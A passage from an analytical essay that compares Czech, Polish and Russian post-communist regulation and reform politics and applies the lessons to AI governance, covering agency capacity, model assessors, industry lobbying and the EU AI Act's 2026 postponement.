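Faster growth may also have helped Poland's stock market, because growing firms need more capital. Polish industrial production rose by almost three-quarters between 1991 and 1998, while Czech production fell slightly. But some of Poland's growth came from new firms that had raised money by selling shares, so the market probably helped growth too. Banks were not a good alternative source of capital for Czech firms, because they lent mainly to the largest companies and were themselves harmed by tunnelling.

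Hungary's rules were stricter than the Czech ones and looser than the Polish ones, and its results also fell in between. Five new private firms had listed there by 1998, and companies raised about $80 million by selling shares in 1997 and 1998. Hungary is a less clean comparison than the other two because it had sold many of its best firms to foreigners.

The Czech reformers had hoped that firms promising in their charters to treat investors well would attract money and the rest would fail. But well-run companies were also the most rewarding to rob, so tunnelling did not spare them. Voluntary remedies did little. The investment funds formed an association, but some of its powerful members were themselves tunnelling. Several companies listed their shares in Vienna and Berlin, but their managers behaved no differently because Czech law still governed them. Even strict charters would have depended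 on the same weak courts for enforcement.

In 1996 the Czech government began to require disclosure of large stakes and to restrict trading away from the exchange, and in April 1998 it created an independent commission. The original mistake could therefore be reversed legally, though this took about five years. But the new rules did not by themselves return the shares that investors had lost in the meantime.

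### Law on paper and law in use

Evidence from a larger set of countries supports the same conclusion. Pistor (2000), in *Patterns of Legal Change*, coded shareholder and creditor rights in 24 transition economies for each year from 1990 to 1998. The laws converged, mainly because foreign advisers helped draft them and the European Union required candidate countries to align their laws with its own. Pre-communist legal traditions explained little of the pattern. Legal change also tended to follow economic change, which suggests that governments often wrote rules for problems they already had.

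Pistor, Raiser and Gelfer (2000), in *Law and Finance in Transition Economies*, asked whether better laws helped firms raise money from outside. They found that the effectiveness of legal institutions mattered much more than the content of the laws, although shareholders' and creditors' rights had improved a great deal on paper. By contrast, economists had found that in 49 countries outside the region, stronger protection on paper went with more liquid stock markets. This may be because courts and agencies in many of those countries already worked well enough for a change in the law's text to have some effect, unlike those in much of the post-communist world.

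This research is limited because effectiveness is much harder to measure than the contents of a statute, and researchers often have to rely on the opinions of experts or business people. Such opinions can be badly wrong, as they were in the Czech case. In 1996, at the height of tunnelling, the EBRD rated Czech laws as more effective than Polish ones. The Heritage Foundation, an American think tank that favours light regulation, gave the Czech Republic its best possible score for regulation three years in a row. Brokers and fund managers, who used the market every day and were asked more specific questions, gave a more accurate picture. When a business magazine surveyed them in March 1996 about disclosure, insider trading and the treatment of small shareholders, they ranked Poland first of four countries, Hungary second, the Czech Republic third and Russia last.

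Some evidence also helps explain why a law that works in one country fails in another. Lawyers call a law copied or adapted from abroad a legal transplant. In *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect*, Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard (2001) used data from 49 countries to study what makes legal institutions effective. They found that how a country had received its law mattered more than which legal family, such as French or German civil law, the law came from. Legal institutions worked better where a country had developed its own law, had adapted the foreign law to local conditions, or had a population that already knew the law's basic principles.

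Poland fits this account reasonably well. Its company law went back to a 1934 code that had survived communism with many changes, whereas the Czechs had scrapped more of their pre-war law and adopted a new commercial code in 1992. So part of Poland's advantage may have been familiarity, which clever design in 1991 could not have given the Czechs. This is consistent with Pistor's finding about legal traditions, because a country's history may have had little influence on the content of its new statutes but still affected how well people could use them.

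### A company law that enforces itself

If the courts are weak and a good regulator takes years to build, a legislature might try to write a law that hardly needs either. Bernard Black and Reinier Kraakman proposed such a law in 1996 in *A Self-Enforcing Model of Corporate Law*, which grew out of their work on Russia's company law. They wanted to give decisions to people inside the company who had a reason to protect themselves. Cumulative voting, for example, lets shareholders put all their votes behind one candidate, so a large minority can elect a director even if the majority objects. When a director has a personal interest in a deal, shareholders or directors without one must approve it. Black and Kraakman also preferred clear rules to broad standards, because even an inexperienced judge can tell whether a vote took place.

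Poland had a device of this kind, which let shareholders with a fifth of the shares elect a director. In the Czech Republic, a bare majority could choose every shareholder-elected director. The Polish rule may have helped, though Glaeser and colleagues doubted that differences in company law could explain much.

Russia was the main test of the idea that a law can be written to leave less work to officials, and the idea mostly failed there. Voting rules protect minority shareholders only if somebody counts the votes honestly, and many Russian directors made sure that nobody did. A law can reduce the work left to officials, but it still depends on the rest being done.

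The Polish law took the opposite approach on one important point in using a very vague standard, "honest trading." The vagueness helped a competent commission, because brokers could not escape punishment by inventing a trick that nobody had listed, but a corrupt or incompetent commission could have used it to harass them. A legislature with a weak agency that it expects to improve can therefore reasonably begin with clear rules and adopt broad standards once the agency is strong.

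### Whether fast privatization weakened the state

Capacity may also depend on the reforms themselves. Hamm, King and Stuckler (2012), in *Mass Privatization, State Capacity, and Economic Growth in Post-Communist Countries*, argue that mass privatization weakened the state, whereas its supporters had expected the new owners to demand better institutions. In their account, giving away state firms deprived governments of the firms' profits. The new owners were often too scattered to control their managers, and badly run firms traded by barter and stopped paying tax. Governments could then no longer pay their officials properly, which made the officials easier to bribe and the governments less able to police the firms.

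Hamm and colleagues counted a country as a mass privatizer if its privatization program covered at least a quarter of its large enterprises. Over the 1990s, other things being equal, those countries had about 20 percent lower government spending and at least 16 percent lower output per person. The study also used a survey of several thousand managers. In the mass-privatizing countries, firms with domestic private owners were 78 percent more likely than state firms to use barter, 56 percent more likely to have overdue taxes, and 41 percent less likely to have invested.

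The firm-level results fit the explanation about unpaid taxes, but the country-level results are less reliable. Outside the former Soviet Union, mass privatization had no statistically significant effect on government spending, so the finding depends largely on countries that were collapsing in other ways at the same time. Government spending also falls when output falls, which makes it a poor measure of state capacity during a depression. When Hamm and colleagues adjusted for the factors that had led countries to choose mass privatization, the estimated loss of output rose to almost 43 percent. They take this as support, but it could equally mean that the estimate depends heavily on how one sets up the equation.

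Their firm-level comparison has problems too. The survey did not record how each firm was privatized, so they counted every privatized firm without foreign investment in a mass-privatizing country as mass-privatized. They also had no usable data on firms' performance before privatization. Citing other studies, they argue that governments tended to privatize the better firms first, which would make the poor results stronger evidence against mass privatization.

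Bennett, Estrin and Urga (2007), in *Methods of privatization and economic growth in transition economies*, had reached the opposite conclusion about growth. Using data for 1990 to 2003, they found that voucher privatization was the only method significantly linked to faster growth, and they speculated that its speed was the reason. The two studies define their categories differently and cover different years, although Hamm and colleagues report that a longer period did not change their results. Competent researchers looking at much the same countries disagree about whether the effect was good or bad, which is a good reason not to base any policy on either estimate.

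The Czech Republic is a difficult case for both sides. It gave away its firms faster than almost any other country, yet it remained one of the richest in the region and attracted plenty of foreign investment. Hamm and colleagues treat it as an outlier because of its industrial history and its border with Germany. They add that by 1999 it had the worst scores in Central and Eastern Europe for property rights, government effectiveness and growth, and that the state took back many voucher-privatized firms before selling them to foreigners. A rich country could evidently withstand several years of bad regulation, but the economic damage was still considerable.

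### What AI agencies can find out

No study has applied any of this to AI, so what follows is inference. The Polish case suggests judging an AI agency by how easily it can find out what a developer is doing, whether its officials gain anything by finding a violation, and what they can do when they find one.

The main AI oversight bodies have quite different powers. The EU's AI Office has the strongest legal position, because the European Commission can act through it to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models and impose fines. The UK set up its AI Security Institute, and the US its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to test models and develop ways of measuring danger. Their access to models depended on agreements with the companies. A body like this can become very good at finding problems and still have no power to impose penalties itself.

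They also began with very different resources. The British institute started in 2023 with £100 million. In 2024 the Commission planned more than 140 staff for its AI Office, and the US Congress provided up to $10 million for the American center's predecessor. Headcounts and budgets are poor measures of capacity on their own. An agency with 140 staff but no one able to examine a frontier model would still face the high costs in the last column of the table, while a much smaller one with that expertise might not.

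All three bodies belong to larger organizations with other aims. The AI Office is part of the Commission, which also wants European AI companies to grow. The British institute is part of the department responsible for science and technology, and the American center is part of the Commerce Department. This does not make them captured, or even indifferent, as the Czech finance ministry was. But the Bank Śląski case is a reason to ask what would happen if one of them wanted to act against a company its own minister was courting.

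Within the EU, national authorities must supervise many ordinary uses of AI, such as hiring. The AI Act requires each member state to give its authority adequate money and qualified people, but this requirement has little practical effect until a finance ministry provides the funds. In a sense the Act is a legal transplant in all 27 countries, because none of them wrote it alone and each has to apply it through its own administration. If Berkowitz and colleagues are right, it should work best where officials and companies already know its basic ideas, for instance from product safety law, and where the authority has some room to adapt its methods. A country outside Europe that copies the text without either advantage should expect less from it.

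The most serious problem is probably how hard it is to find out whether an AI model is dangerous. Polish regulators could read a balance sheet, and accountants had agreed for generations on roughly what one should contain. AI regulators have no comparably settled way to assess a model, and much of the relevant evidence is on the developer's own computers.

Outside assessors depend on AI companies for access to the models they assess. METR, an independent evaluator, has no legal right to that access and tests only the models that developers let it examine. Companies with a lot to hide have less reason than others to grant access.

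Even a willing developer can decide which internal data an assessor sees and how much of it the assessor may publish. It may have a good reason to withhold some of it, such as keeping useful research from competitors, but readers then cannot check the assessor's conclusions against the evidence.

A public agency with a legal right to the data could remove part of this difficulty. It could read all the evidence, keep the commercially sensitive parts secret and act on what it found, much as Poland's commission could inspect a brokerage firm's books without the firm's consent. The agency would need people who understand the data, and AI companies want to hire the same people. If it cannot match the companies' pay, it might borrow specialists for a year or two. They would bring skill, but they may also be thinking about their next job, which can make the reward for finding violations negative.

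Licensing outside assessors, on the Polish model, could help with both problems. Developers would have to use an assessor from an approved list, and the agency could remove any assessor who overlooked something serious. Assessors now risk losing access if they displease a developer, but under licensing they would have at least as much to fear from the regulator. AI developers can sell directly to users, so there is no exact equivalent of the stockbroker. But many rent computing power from a few cloud companies, which could report the largest training runs, much as custodian banks in Warsaw monitored what the funds did with their assets.

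Like the Polish commission, an AI agency could have the advantage of starting with only a few firms. There are about as many frontier developers as there were companies listed in Warsaw in 1991. Each developer will be far harder to understand than a Polish manufacturer, but the agency's first staff would not have to learn on a thousand cases at once.

Self-enforcing rules look less promising for AI than for company law. A minority shareholder owns part of the company and can vote, but most people a dangerous model might hurt have no connection with its developer. Employees come closest to those shareholders because they can see what the developer is doing. A law that protects employees who report a broken safety commitment therefore applies Black and Kraakman's idea. It needs little from the agency at first, though someone still has to read the reports and follow them up.

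Politicians frustrated with an agency will be tempted to demand more penalties from it. In the model, this works only if officials have the means to investigate. Otherwise, they will fine whatever is easiest to prove, such as a missing form, and a careful developer who filed late will suffer more than a reckless one whose paperwork was in order. A government in that position would do better to start with disclosure, agreed tests and staff who can interpret the results.

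## How early winners block later reform

A regulator can also stay weak because somebody profits from its weakness. In the post-communist transitions, people who had gained from the first reforms often did more to stop later ones than did the workers, pensioners and officials who stood to lose from reform. When the transitions began, most economists expected the resistance to come from these losers, and asked how a government could get painful measures past them.

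### Two theories of who stops reform

The older theory is called the J-curve, because a graph of living standards that fall after a reform and then rise above their old level looks roughly like a J. A government can close loss-making factories and cut subsidies at once, but new firms take years to grow, so voters feel the losses while the gains are still only a promise. The losers are also easier to organize, because closing a shipyard badly hurts a few thousand people in one town, whereas low inflation helps everyone a little. According to the theory, politicians therefore either soften their reforms in advance or lose office to successors who reverse them. The usual advice was to insulate reformers from voters until enough people had begun to gain.

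Hellman (1998), in *Winners Take All*, reversed this theory. In his account, the first reforms open gaps between the parts of the economy that the government has freed and the parts it still controls. A few well-placed people make fortunes from these gaps. They support reform while the gaps are opening, then try to block the steps that would close them. They don't want the planned economy back, since it gave them no such chances. Hellman called the outcome a partial reform equilibrium, in which the economy stays half-reformed because some people profit from its distortions. Elections alone do little to prevent this, because governments decide on licences, tariffs and bank rules all year round, and a small, rich group can follow every decision.

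The J-curve theory implies that the governments most exposed to voters will reform least, but Hellman expected them to reform most because the many people who lose from partial reform can vote.

The early record fits Hellman's account better than the J-curve theory. Voters removed reform governments in Hungary, Poland, Slovakia, Bulgaria, Estonia and Lithuania. Yet Hellman found that the World Bank's liberalization scores fell in only two post-communist countries between 1989 and 1994, in each case from 0.9 to 0.8 on a scale that ends at 1. Elections slowed some reforms, such as large-scale privatization in Poland and Lithuania, but socialist parties in Hungary and Lithuania introduced tough stabilization programs after winning. The scores stop too early to rule out later backlashes, though the J-curve theory places the danger of backlash in these first years.

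### Oil at two prices

Åslund (1999), in *Why Has Russia's Economic Transformation Been So Arduous?*, traced how one such gap produced fortunes and a lobby to protect them. Under Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, a 1988 law let the managers of state enterprises set up private firms that traded with the enterprises they managed. The government also increased the number of enterprises allowed to trade abroad from 213 in 1988 to almost 20,000 in 1990, but it kept fixing the domestic price of oil. In December 1991 that price was 50 cents a ton, 0.4 percent of the world price.

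Suppose the manager of a state oil company also owned a private trading firm. The state company, which had paid to produce the oil, sold the firm 10,000 tons of crude at the official price of $0.50 a ton, for $5,000. The manager used connections in the foreign trade administration to get an export licence and a quota. The firm then sold the oil abroad at the world price, about $125 a ton, for $1.25 million, and kept the money in a foreign bank.

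This worked so well only because the economy was half reformed. Under full planning, the manager could not have owned the firm or exported the oil. With free prices and free exports, the state company could have sold to anyone at close to the world price, leaving the trading firm an ordinary margin. But an unsupervised manager could still have sold cheaply to their own firm, much as the owners of Yukos apparently did later. Closing the price gap permanently required both free prices and someone to police self-dealing.

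In early 1992 Yegor Gaidar's reform government tried to free oil prices and exports. The oil managers objected that Russian industry would collapse if it had to pay world prices, and the communists supported them. The argument had some basis, since many factories ran on almost free energy, but the managers also had a fortune to lose. Viktor Chernomyrdin, who led the energy lobby, replaced the liberal energy minister in May and Gaidar in December. In 1993 the average domestic oil price was still only 8.3 percent of the world price. The government freed commodity prices that year, but the lobbies kept them low through limits on exports.

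Such gains came from subsidized imports and cheap credit as well as from oil and metals. Åslund (1999), in *The End of Rent-Seeking*, describes importers of essential food who bought dollars at 1 percent of the official exchange rate. Firms borrowed from the central bank at 10 or 25 percent a year while prices rose by 2,500 percent. He estimated that cheap exports, subsidized imports and cheap credit together were worth about 75 percent of Russia's national output in 1992. The ruble's collapse inflates that figure because it made any gain in dollars look enormous relative to output measured in rubles.

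Established traders also fought newcomers. In January 1992 Yeltsin allowed anyone to trade anywhere at any price, and tens of thousands of people began selling in the streets. The established traders complained to the mayors of the big cities. Moscow's mayor banned street trading in April, and other mayors followed.

The arrangement was less stable than the word "equilibrium" suggests. In September 1993 the government abolished subsidized credit by simple decree, and hardly anyone demanded it back. The last import subsidies ended by the close of the year. Åslund attributes this to several causes: people had learned not to hold rubles, so printing money brought in less; journalists had exposed the schemes; the IMF had made a loan conditional on ending them; and Yeltsin had just dissolved a hostile parliament. But well-connected groups soon obtained new privileges. A sports fund, for example,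 won the right to import alcohol and tobacco tax-free, which by one estimate cost the state as much as $10 billion.

Åslund also argues that privatization itself did little to enrich managers. In July 1997 the stock market valued Russian companies at about 22 percent of a year's output. Managers held about a fifth of the shares, so their stake was worth roughly 4.5 percent of a year's output. But Boycko and colleagues had concluded from the voucher auctions that share prices were low partly because buyers expected managers to take the profits, so low prices cannot show that managers gained little.

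### The countries in the middle

If partial reform helps a few people at everyone else's expense, half-reformed countries should have done worse than thorough reformers and also worse than countries that hardly reformed. Hellman sorted the countries that had avoided war into four groups by how far they had liberalized:

| Group | Output in 1994 as a share of 1989 | Rise in the Gini coefficient, 1987–88 to 1993–94 |
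| --- | --- | --- |
| Advanced reformers | 83% | 18% |
| High intermediate reformers | 65% | 43% |
| Low intermediate reformers | 57% | 53% |
| Slow reformers | 72% | 30% |

The middle groups did worst on both measures. They had also reformed most unevenly, moving far ahead in some areas and lagging in others. In Russia, the richest fifth of the population increased its share of income by 20 percentage points.

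Hellman warned that neither the pattern in inequality nor the link between frequent changes of government and reform could support a causal claim. The output figures need just as much caution because, as he mentions in a footnote, Åslund, Boone and Johnson found no direct link between the extent of reform and the fall in output after controlling for other conditions, although they did not test whether output fell most at intermediate levels of reform.

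The grouping is also a problem because Hellman's high intermediate group includes Estonia and Lithuania, which Havrylyshyn and colleagues count among the rapid reformers. These countries started later than Poland and lost most of their Soviet trade, so their output would probably have fallen steeply by 1994 whatever they did. They then completed their reforms. Data from 1994 alone cannot distinguish countries whose reforms had stalled from those still reforming. The differences in inequality had also largely disappeared by 2010.

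### Testing the theories against each other

Slantchev (2005), in *The Political Economy of Simultaneous Transitions*, tested both theories on yearly data from 25 countries up to 1999. He had no measure of reform that covered the whole period, so he used low inflation and economic growth as signs of successful reform. For an otherwise typical country, his model predicted inflation of about 55 percent under democracy and over 110 percent under authoritarian rule. It also predicted that output per person would be about 24 percent below its 1987 level under democracy and 32 percent below under authoritarian rule.

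The J-curve theory also predicts that high unemployment will endanger reform, especially where the unemployed can vote. Slantchev found no sign of this. In the model, a democracy's output was 28 percent below the 1987 level when unemployment was 4 percent, but only 20 percent below when unemployment was 20 percent. This does not show that job losses help growth, because unemployment may have been high where a government had already closed hopeless factories. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that angry jobless voters were the main obstacle to reform.

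One result gave some support to the J-curve theory, since governments that stayed in office longer had lower inflation and better growth. But the effect was strong under authoritarian rule and barely visible in democracies, where the theory predicts it should matter most.

Slantchev thought the winners' influence was extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to measure systematically, because they use private contacts and loopholes. He measured political rights and civil liberties instead, assuming that early winners have less influence in freer countries. His test therefore counts against the J-curve theory but doesn't show that early winners were the real obstacle to reform. Democracies may have done better for other reasons, such as more honest officials.

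A survey of firms gives somewhat more direct evidence about the winners. Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann's *Seize the state, seize the day* used the term "capture economy" for countries where some firms shape the rules to their own advantage. In state capture, a firm pays a legislator or minister to write a rule in its favour, rather than bribing an inspector to ignore one. Hellman and Kaufmann's *State Capture in Transition* reports that in 1999 researchers asked managers at nearly 4,000 firms in 22 countries whether payments to shape the rules affected them and whether their own firms made them.

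In countries with a lot of capture, the firms that paid grew more than twice as fast as the others, but firms as a whole grew less than half as fast as in countries with little capture. Paying brought few advantages where capture was rare. At any given pace of economic reform, capture was much less common where civil liberties were stronger. The managers were reporting on their own bribery, so the survey probably missed some of it, and fast-growing firms may have had more money for bribes. Even so, Hellman's theory predicts this pattern of large gains for the payers and slow growth for everyone else.

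### Owners who do not ask for courts

Reform can also stall when no owner is powerful enough to buy a law. In a later version of the model by Hoff and Stiglitz, asset stripping can spread from a few owners to most of them. The rule of law becomes more likely as more owners support it, but owners who strip assets don't support it. An owner who builds up a firm gets 1 under the rule of law and a quarter without it, while an owner who strips assets gets between 0 and 1, depending on their talent for stripping.

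In this example, if every owner built value, the rule of law would be certain and nobody would gain by stripping assets. But if 10 percent of owners strip, the chance of the rule of law falls to 81 percent. Building is then worth about 0.86 on average, so the 14 percent of owners who can get more than that by stripping will do so, which lowers the chance again. This continues until two-thirds of owners are stripping and the rule of law has a one-in-nine chance.

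The model assumes that owners can foresee these odds, and it leaves out people who don't own firms but might want courts. It does fit the 1999 survey, in which about three-quarters of firms in Russia, Ukraine, Moldova and Kyrgyzstan lacked confidence that the legal system would uphold their contracts and property rights. Hoff and Stiglitz add that free movement of capital made stripping more attractive, because owners could move their money to a country whose courts would protect it.

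### What the oligarchs wanted

By 2003 the largest Russian fortunes belonged to a small group of businessmen known as oligarchs. Guriev and Rachinsky (2005), in *The Role of Oligarchs in Russian Capitalism*, traced the ownership of about 1,700 large firms and found that 22 business groups controlled about 40 percent of the sample by sales or employment. A minority of the oligarchs had won their firms in the loans-for-shares auctions. Many of the younger ones had made their first money in the late 1980s from the gap between state and market prices. They used it to buy companies once privatization began, so early gains from partial reform could turn into lasting power.

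At least some of the oligarchs appear to have begun developing their firms by 2002, rather than only looting them. Between 2001 and 2002, productivity in their firms grew about 8 percentage points faster than in firms with other private Russian owners. This one good year proves little about their skill as managers, because productivity had not grown faster in earlier years and they may have picked firms with better prospects.

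Russia's early winners lobbied selectively. After taking over the country's main business association in 2000, they pressed successfully for lower taxes and freer movement of capital. They did much less for banking reform or a strong competition authority, either of which could have helped new rivals. They also disagreed over trade. Steel exporters wanted Russia to join the World Trade Organization, while the owners of car factories fought it and won tariffs on used foreign cars. Guriev and Rachinsky estimated that the tariffs gave Russian carmakers an advantage of $2,000 to $4,000 on cars that sold for $4,000 to $8,000.

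President Vladimir Putin ended the oligarchs' political power without making the state more accountable. In 2000 he offered to leave their property alone if they paid taxes and did not use their power against him. Khodorkovsky financed opposition parties and went to prison. Guriev and Rachinsky expected corrupt officials to demand more money from the remaining oligarchs, who could no longer resist. Influence over the rules had passed from the oligarchs to officials whom voters could not easily remove.

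### When the opposition would undo everything

Competitive elections can themselves discourage investment if the main parties want very different economic policies. In *Building States and Markets After Communism*, Frye defines "polarization" as the distance on economic policy between a country's leader and the largest opposition party. When polarization is low, a firm can invest in new machinery without much fear that the next government will change the rules, and taxes on its profits pay for pensions and courts. High polarization makes the firm invest less, which reduces tax revenue. The government then has less money for pensions and more reason to buy support with tax breaks and cheap state property.

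Poland had low polarization in the early 1990s because its former communist party had come to accept a market economy. Russia and Bulgaria were highly polarized, and both reformed unevenly. If Frye is right, the J-curve theory was partly correct, because the fear of a reversal could do damage even though voters seldom brought one about. He also found that polarized countries were more unequal, though he could not tell which caused the other. If inequality came first, the fortunes made from partial reform may have helped create the polarization that then kept reform from being completed.

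### Complete is not the same as fast

Hellman's evidence supports the claim that it is dangerous to leave a profitable gap open while the people who profit from it hold power. Åslund cites Hellman in support of radical reform, but this claim is narrower than saying a government should do everything at once.

A fast reform can leave a gap between free and controlled prices, as Russia's did when it freed most prices in January 1992 but kept oil under control. A slower reform can avoid stalling partway. Hungary's first elected government chose gradual over radical reform, yet Hellman places Hungary among the advanced reformers. His slow reformers also lost less output than his middle groups, so starting quickly did not help a country that then stopped halfway.

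Building courts and regulators takes longer than freeing prices, so even the most thorough reform program has gaps for a time. Later reform then depends on whether anyone can restrain the people who profit during that period. Hellman found that countries with more political rights had reformed further, as had countries with broader coalition governments. Both correlations were strong (0.78 and 0.72, where 1 is perfect), but countries with stronger civic traditions may have been better at both democracy and reform.

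The evidence therefore supports reforms that include all the parts that depend on each other, under a government that the losers can vote out. It offers much less guidance on how long they should take.

### Who gains from AI rules and from their absence

Applying these findings to AI is again an inference. The comparison is limited because an oil trader in 1992 added almost nothing of value, while AI companies mostly earn money from products people choose to buy. An AI company that opposes a rule may therefore be protecting something useful as well as its profits.

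*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* describes the economist George Stigler's argument that firms with a lot at stake in a rule will lobby harder than a public in which each person has only a little at stake. Firms can gain influence without bribery, since officials may depend on the industry for expertise or future jobs, and companies can influence which questions reach the agenda.

The companies' political spending has grown quickly. OpenAI reported to Congress that it spent $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and about $3 million in 2025. Meta reported about $26 million in 2025, though that covers all its lobbying, not just lobbying on AI. In August 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched a political fund called Leading the Future with more than $100 million in commitments. Its first target was Alex Bores, a candidate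 for Congress who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act. Meta set up separate funds for state elections.

Much of this effort concerned state laws. In March 2025 OpenAI proposed that the federal government shield AI companies from state rules in return for voluntary cooperation. Two months later the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. In December 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

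The companies and their backers want one national standard. They say that dozens of different state laws would slow American developers, to China's benefit, and would hurt startups most because they cannot afford large legal departments. This argument is reasonable, and in Hellman's terms it could even be an argument for completeness, since a national law can cover gaps between the states. The law would complete the system if it replaced state rules with real duties. If it replaced them with almost nothing, it would create a gap that those who benefit from it could preserve just by blocking the next bill.

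AI companies disagree with one another, as the Russian steelmakers and carmakers did. Anthropic opposed the ten-year ban. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused the company of using fear to obtain rules that would damage startups. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who support AI safeguards, saying that companies building AI have a responsibility to help make it serve the public.

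Sacks's accusation describes a real possibility, whatever Anthropic's motives. If every developer must spend $5 million a year on audits, a company with $10 billion in revenue can easily afford it, but one with $20 million may have to close. Moscow's traders used the mayor's ban on street selling in much the same way. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had supported a California law that exempts smaller developers. That answers the objection for that law, but an audit rule without such an exemption would still deserve suspicion.

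Exemptions create winners too. A company whose older product is exempt from a new law has a reason to keep selling that product and to oppose any bill that would end the exemption. A developer just below a size threshold also has a reason to oppose such a bill. Hellman's theory suggests putting an end date on exemptions in the original law. Beneficiaries would then have to win a vote to keep their exemption, rather than just block a bill to end it.

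The 2025 Senate vote shows that the industry did not have a veto over AI policy, even when some of its richest companies wanted a ban on state AI laws. Lobbying totals alone do not measure the industry's influence, because companies also spend money on fights they lose. It would be more informative to track which duties legislators remove from bills between the first draft and the final vote, and who asked them to.

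Frye's work points to a different risk, which is that each new government may undo its predecessor's rules. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required some developers to share safety test results with the government, and Trump revoked it on his first day in office in January 2025. A company that expects such reversals has little reason to hire auditors or redesign its tests. An AI law with support from both main parties may therefore change companies' behaviour more than a stricter one that passes by a single vote.

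## AI laws passed whole and AI laws built in steps

Several governments have regulated AI, some with one broad law and others with a series of narrower rules. The table compares their approaches on speed, sequencing, scope and revisability. Speed is the time from the first draft or bill to adoption.

| | Speed | Sequencing | Scope at the start | Revisability so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
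| EU: AI Act, 2024 | Three years | Bans, then general-purpose models, then high-risk uses | Most sectors, plus general-purpose models | One set of amendments, two years after adoption |
| South Korea: AI Basic Act, 2024 | About seven months, after earlier bills lapsed | Duties from January 2026, most fines at least a year later | Generative, high-impact and frontier AI | Amendments before and after it took effect |
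| Colorado: AI Act, 2024 | Five weeks | Main duties all on one date | AI used in decisions about jobs, housing, credit and similar matters | One postponement, then repeal before it took effect |
| China: generative AI measures, 2023 | Three months | One technology after another since 2022 | Generative services open to the public | Regulators can rewrite them without a new statute |
| UK: no general AI law | Not applicable | Guidance from existing regulators first | Principles for all sectors, few new duties | Guidance is easy to change |
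| California: SB 53, 2025 | Nine months | Disclosure and incident reports, after the veto of a stricter bill | Frontier developers | Ordinary statute, in force since January 2026 |
| New York: RAISE Act, 2025 | Nine months | Disclosure and incident reports from January 2027 | Frontier developers | Changes agreed before the governor signed |

Colorado passed a broad law in five weeks and the EU took three years, so breadth alone did not determine speed. But in the EU, South Korea and Colorado, the legislature's deadline for companies to comply approached or passed before anyone had settled the details of how to do so.

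### One act for the whole European Union

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, modelling it on product safety law and sorting AI by use. The act bans a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and imposes heavy duties on sellers of systems for uses it classes as high-risk. These uses include ranking job applicants, estimating whether someone can repay a loan, and serving as a safety component in a product such as a lift. The seller of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, check the data used to develop it, keep records, make human oversight possible and complete an assessment before putting it on the market.

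The proposal had no separate duties for general-purpose models, which have no single use to classify. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while legislators were still working on the text. In June 2023, the European Parliament added duties for the models behind such services. The final act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them. Developers of the most capable ones, which the act generally identifies by training computation above 10^25 operations, must also assess and reduce serious risks.

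Both camps can cite this episode. A comprehensive law gave Parliament an obvious place to put the new duties. But the law covers the most important AI products of the years after it was proposed partly because it passed slowly. If the Union had adopted the proposal within a year, the law would have missed those products, and reopening it would have taken another full legislative procedure.

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* entered into force on August 1, 2024, and its parts were to apply on four later dates. The bans came first, in February 2025, followed by the duties for general-purpose models in August 2025. Most high-risk duties were due in August 2026, and those for AI inside regulated products a year later. This order was sensible because the high-risk duties need much more technical detail than the bans.

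Much of that detail was supposed to come from technical standards written by European standards bodies. The act requires a high-risk system to be accurate enough for its purpose, but a company that sells applicant-ranking software needs to know which accuracy test to run, on whose applications, and how large a difference between men and women is too large. A company that followed the standards could presume it was complying with the law. The Commission wanted the standards by spring 2025, but the standards bodies missed that date.

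In November 2025 the Commission proposed a postponement in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025). According to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*, talks on the proposal failed once in late April 2026 and succeeded on May 7 after nine hours. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect on July 27, six days before the deadline it postponed. Most high-risk duties now apply from December 2, 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products from August 2, 2028. The law firm Lewis Silkin, in *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), described the changes as the first formal amendments to the act.

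The EU said it moved the dates because the standards and other guidance were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise companies. In the terms of the 1990s debate, the duties were complementary to institutions that did not exist yet. Setting rules before having the means to apply them is a much less harmful mistake than Russia's, which was to sell its firms before it had rules for them, because a postponed duty can still begin later. But a company that had prepared for August 2026 had spent money its competitors could put off spending, and it learned only that summer that the deadline would move.

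### Systems launched before the deadline

The postponement also extended the act's exemption for systems on the market before the deadline, which are subject to the high-risk duties only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The 2026 amendments make clear that the exemption covers a type and model of system, not just the copies sold before the deadline.

A company that sells its applicant-ranking program to one employer in November 2027 can keep selling it for years without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as the design stays essentially the same. A competitor that launches a similar program in January 2028 has to meet all of them. Before the amendments, the first company would have had to launch by August 2026 to qualify for this exemption, so the postponement gave companies sixteen more months.

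The exemption does not cover the act's bans, which apply to old and new systems alike. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even if they are otherwise exempt, but systems for private buyers have no such deadline.

Legislators exempted older systems because a company may no longer have records showing how it chose its training data five years ago, and because forcing it to withdraw a working product could harm the people who rely on it. But the exemption also discourages companies from redesigning old systems, even to make them fairer or safer, because a significant change triggers all the duties at once.

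How long the exemptions last will depend on what authorities count as a significant change. Companies that build on someone else's general-purpose model often replace it with a newer one. If authorities treat each replacement as a significant change, most exemptions may run out within a few years. Otherwise, an old product could have an advantage well into the 2030s.

### Correction, overreach or lobbying

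People disagree about what the postponement shows about the AI Act. It may have been a useful correction by legislators who noticed a practical problem. The act may have been too ambitious, because nobody knew how to meet some of its requirements. Or companies may have used the late standards as an excuse to weaken rules they disliked. The 2026 amendments contain some evidence for each view.

The official reasons fit the correction account, and legislators kept the main high-risk duties. They also made the law stricter in places, which makes it unlikely that they only wanted to please the industry. They banned AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without consent, starting December 2, 2026. They also gave the AI Office detailed powers over AI systems built on a company's own general-purpose models. The office can enter premises, copy records and impose daily penalties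 of up to 5 percent of a company's average daily income or turnover.

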